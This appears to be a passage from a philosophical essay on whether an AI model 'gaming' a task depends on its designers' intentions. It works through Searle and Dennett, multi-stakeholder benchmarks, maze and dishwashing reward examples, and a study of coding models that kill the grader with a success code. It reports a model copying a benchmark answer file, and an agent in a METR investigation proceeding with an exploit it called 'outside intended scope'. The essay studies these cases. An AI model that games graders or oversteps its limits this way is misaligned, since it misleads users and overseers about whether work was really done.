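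### How each philosopher answers the other

On Searle's view, as Nanay (2006) describes it, a computer's states are about something only because of the programmer, whereas the programmer's own thoughts don't get their meaning from anyone else. Most people who reject this asymmetry argue that a computer's states can have meaning of their own. Dennett instead argues that human meaning is borrowed too. Natural selection designed us much as engineers design a coin detector, but it left no written plans to consult when two interpretations of a person are equally good.

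Searle can answer with his account of the heart. Natural selection explains what caused the heart to develop, but a cause becomes a function only when it serves a purpose. Natural selection has no purposes, so it can't be the source of our purposes. Dennett thinks this position is unstable, because biologists who say that eyes are for seeing already treat natural selection as favouring features *for* what they do. In his view, they must either accept this or stop talking about functions.

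Searle is right that someone can want a stack of bricks without anybody interpreting her. But this doesn't refute Dennett's claim about "glug", because a thought can exist independently of observers and still not settle every case.

Dennett thinks some interpretations are better than others. He says that a sign reading "KEEP OFF THE GRASS" has virtually only one reading, and that Jones knows better than anyone what he meant by the items on his shopping list. Interpretations can be better or worse informed, and more or less contrived. It would be very contrived to interpret Popov's team as hoping for an upside-down brick, so Dennett and Searle should both accept that the flip was gaming.

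Searle and Dennett would disagree about how much authority a designer has over her own past intention. If she insists that she always meant to exclude flicks, although nothing in her notes, plans or earlier conduct bears on the subject, Searle could say that she may simply know what she meant. Dennett would treat her statement as one more interpretation, from someone who is usually well placed to give one. Neither would give any authority to a stranger judging the run.

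### Several people with a stake in one task

Even if each person's intention is an ordinary fact, a task may involve several people with different intentions, not just the model's developer and its user. Suppose a company runs its new model on somebody else's programming benchmark, and the model finds a file of answers and copies them. The benchmark's author wanted to measure whether models can solve the problems, and the copied answers don't show this. The company's marketing staff wanted a high score to advertise, and they have one. Its engineers wanted to know whether the model was ready for customers, and they still don't know. A customer who relies on the score to choose a model wanted working software and may not get it.

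Someone who says "the model gamed the benchmark" is normally referring to the intention of the benchmark's author, because the author decided what the score was supposed to measure. A marketer who replies that the model did exactly what the company needed is referring to a different intention. If both said whose intention they meant, they might find that they don't disagree.

Observers might disagree about whom a model should have served. Großmann emphasises that intentions vary across individuals and groups and often conflict. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process, but Großmann objects that this only moves the problem to defining a fair process. An accuser doesn't have to solve that problem, though. If a model gamed its user's task because its developer had told it to, we could establish that it had gamed the task before deciding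 whether it was right to obey the developer.

A team can be divided without knowing it. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, illustrate reward hacking with an agent that has to get through a maze. Its reward at each step is

$$r(s_t, a_t) = -\lVert \vec{x}_t - \vec{x}_d \rVert^2$$

where $\vec{x}_t$ is its position and $\vec{x}_d$ is the goal, so it does better the closer it gets. The agent learns to go around the maze and not through it. Suppose that two engineers wrote this reward together. One wanted to study how agents find their way through mazes. The other wanted a robot that could reach the far side of a cluttered room, and took the maze to be a convenient obstacle. They never discussed the difference because they never thought of the route around the outside. The detour is contrary to her intention and perfectly good by his.

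It isn't obvious what the team intended. Searle holds that people can have intentions of the form "we intend", as when a violinist plays her part in an orchestra's performance of a symphony. The engineers share an intention like this, that their agent should reach the goal, but it doesn't settle whether the detour is acceptable. The agent gamed the task as one engineer understood it but not as the other did. There may be no answer for the team as a whole, unless the two had agreed to follow something more specific, such as a project plan or a team leader's decisions.

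If the designers met and decided that detours don't count, that would settle how to score future runs, but it would revise what they had jointly intended rather than clarify it. Similarly, Dennett's ruling of "safe" could settle how the baseball game continued, but not which call he had meant to make.

One person can be similarly divided between views of what she is designing. Gilbert and colleagues point out that when designers test a reward by removing parts of it and observing how the agent's behaviour changes, they may be left with several definitions that all work technically but reflect different views of the designer's job. Training an agent to wash dishes, for example, might be like designing a dishwasher or more like teaching a child to wash up. If the designer sees it as building a dishwasher, she chooses a measure of a clean dish and lets the agent find its own method, which may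 change how people use the sink, towels and counter. If she sees it as teaching, she hands over an existing household task and expects the rest of the kitchen to work as before.

Suppose the agent gets every dish clean but occupies the whole counter from morning to night. That is acceptable if the designer was building a dishwasher, but contrary to the lesson if she was teaching one. If she never decided which she was doing, and nothing about her purposes favours either, then both rewards are admissible and it is indeterminate whether the agent gamed the task. Gilbert and colleagues think the difficulty is greatest where people disagree about what counts as good behaviour. Asking more people there would reveal more intentions without making any one of them the standard.

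### When the prompt permits the hack

If gaming depends on intention, changing the intention should change whether a behaviour counts as gaming, even when the behaviour stays the same. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) used training prompts that allow this comparison. Language models were given competitive programming problems and a grader with known weaknesses. For example, a program could shut down the testing process with a success code before it recorded any failures. Each prompt first told the model that its goal was to write Python code that solves the problem, and then described the weaknesses.

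The researchers varied what came next, following earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues. In one version, they told the model to solve problems normally and "not resort to reward hacks". In another, they told it, "Your only goal is for your solution to pass the grading script successfully." They acknowledged that this was an unusual request and said that the task description was only a guide. In a third, they asked the model to hack whenever it could, because this would help the developers understand their training environments, and called hacking "helpful, aligned behavior" in this case.

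Suppose a model submits the same program under all three prompts, and the program only shuts down the tests. If the prompt prohibits hacks, the program clearly violates the stated intention. If passing the grader is the only goal, the program achieves it and can't be accused of falling short. If the developers have asked for hacks to find weaknesses, the program is the kind of thing they asked for. A reader who knows the prompts should therefore judge the three submissions differently, even though the code is identical.

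These differences don't depend on who the reader is. Gaming would be relative to an observer only if two readers could reach opposite verdicts about the same program, given the same prompt and intention, and both be right. The prompts provide no example of this.

A stated intention may not be the real one. A user who writes that passing the tests is the only goal may be exaggerating out of frustration and still want a program that works. The model would then have followed the instruction without doing what the user wanted, and the accusation could still be true. Hu and colleagues had a further purpose, since they were studying how hacking develops during training and did not need the programming problems solved. We therefore have to say whether we are judging the program against the instruction in the prompt, what a user who wrote it would really have wanted, or the aims of the experiment.

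Hu and colleagues don't need to settle this, because their definition of a reward hack doesn't mention intention. For a submission $s$ and a set of test cases $C$, they write

$$RH(s, C) = 1 \iff D(s) \neq \emptyset \,\land\, E_{\text{leaky}}(s, C) = 1 \,\land\, E_{\text{strict}}(s, C) = 0$$

$D(s)$ is the set of known tricks that a detector finds in the code. The formula also requires that the submission pass the weak grader and fail a stricter one that blocks those tricks. It doesn't refer to the prompt, so a program that shuts down the tests is a reward hack even when the prompt asks for one. This is a sensible way to track a technique across conditions, but the label describes how the code passed and isn't an accusation against the model.

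Accusing the model of gaming adds the claim that the code fell short of what somebody intended, and often also blames the model for it. An agent can fall short of an intention it couldn't have recognised. The boat in CoastRunners failed to do what OpenAI's researchers wanted, although it had no concept of a race. But it seems unfair to blame an agent for defying a wish it had no means of discovering. That excuse isn't always available. Großmann quotes from METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, in which one agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so it continued. Learning more about what the designers intended would not settle whether a language model can deserve blame at all, because that depends on the model.
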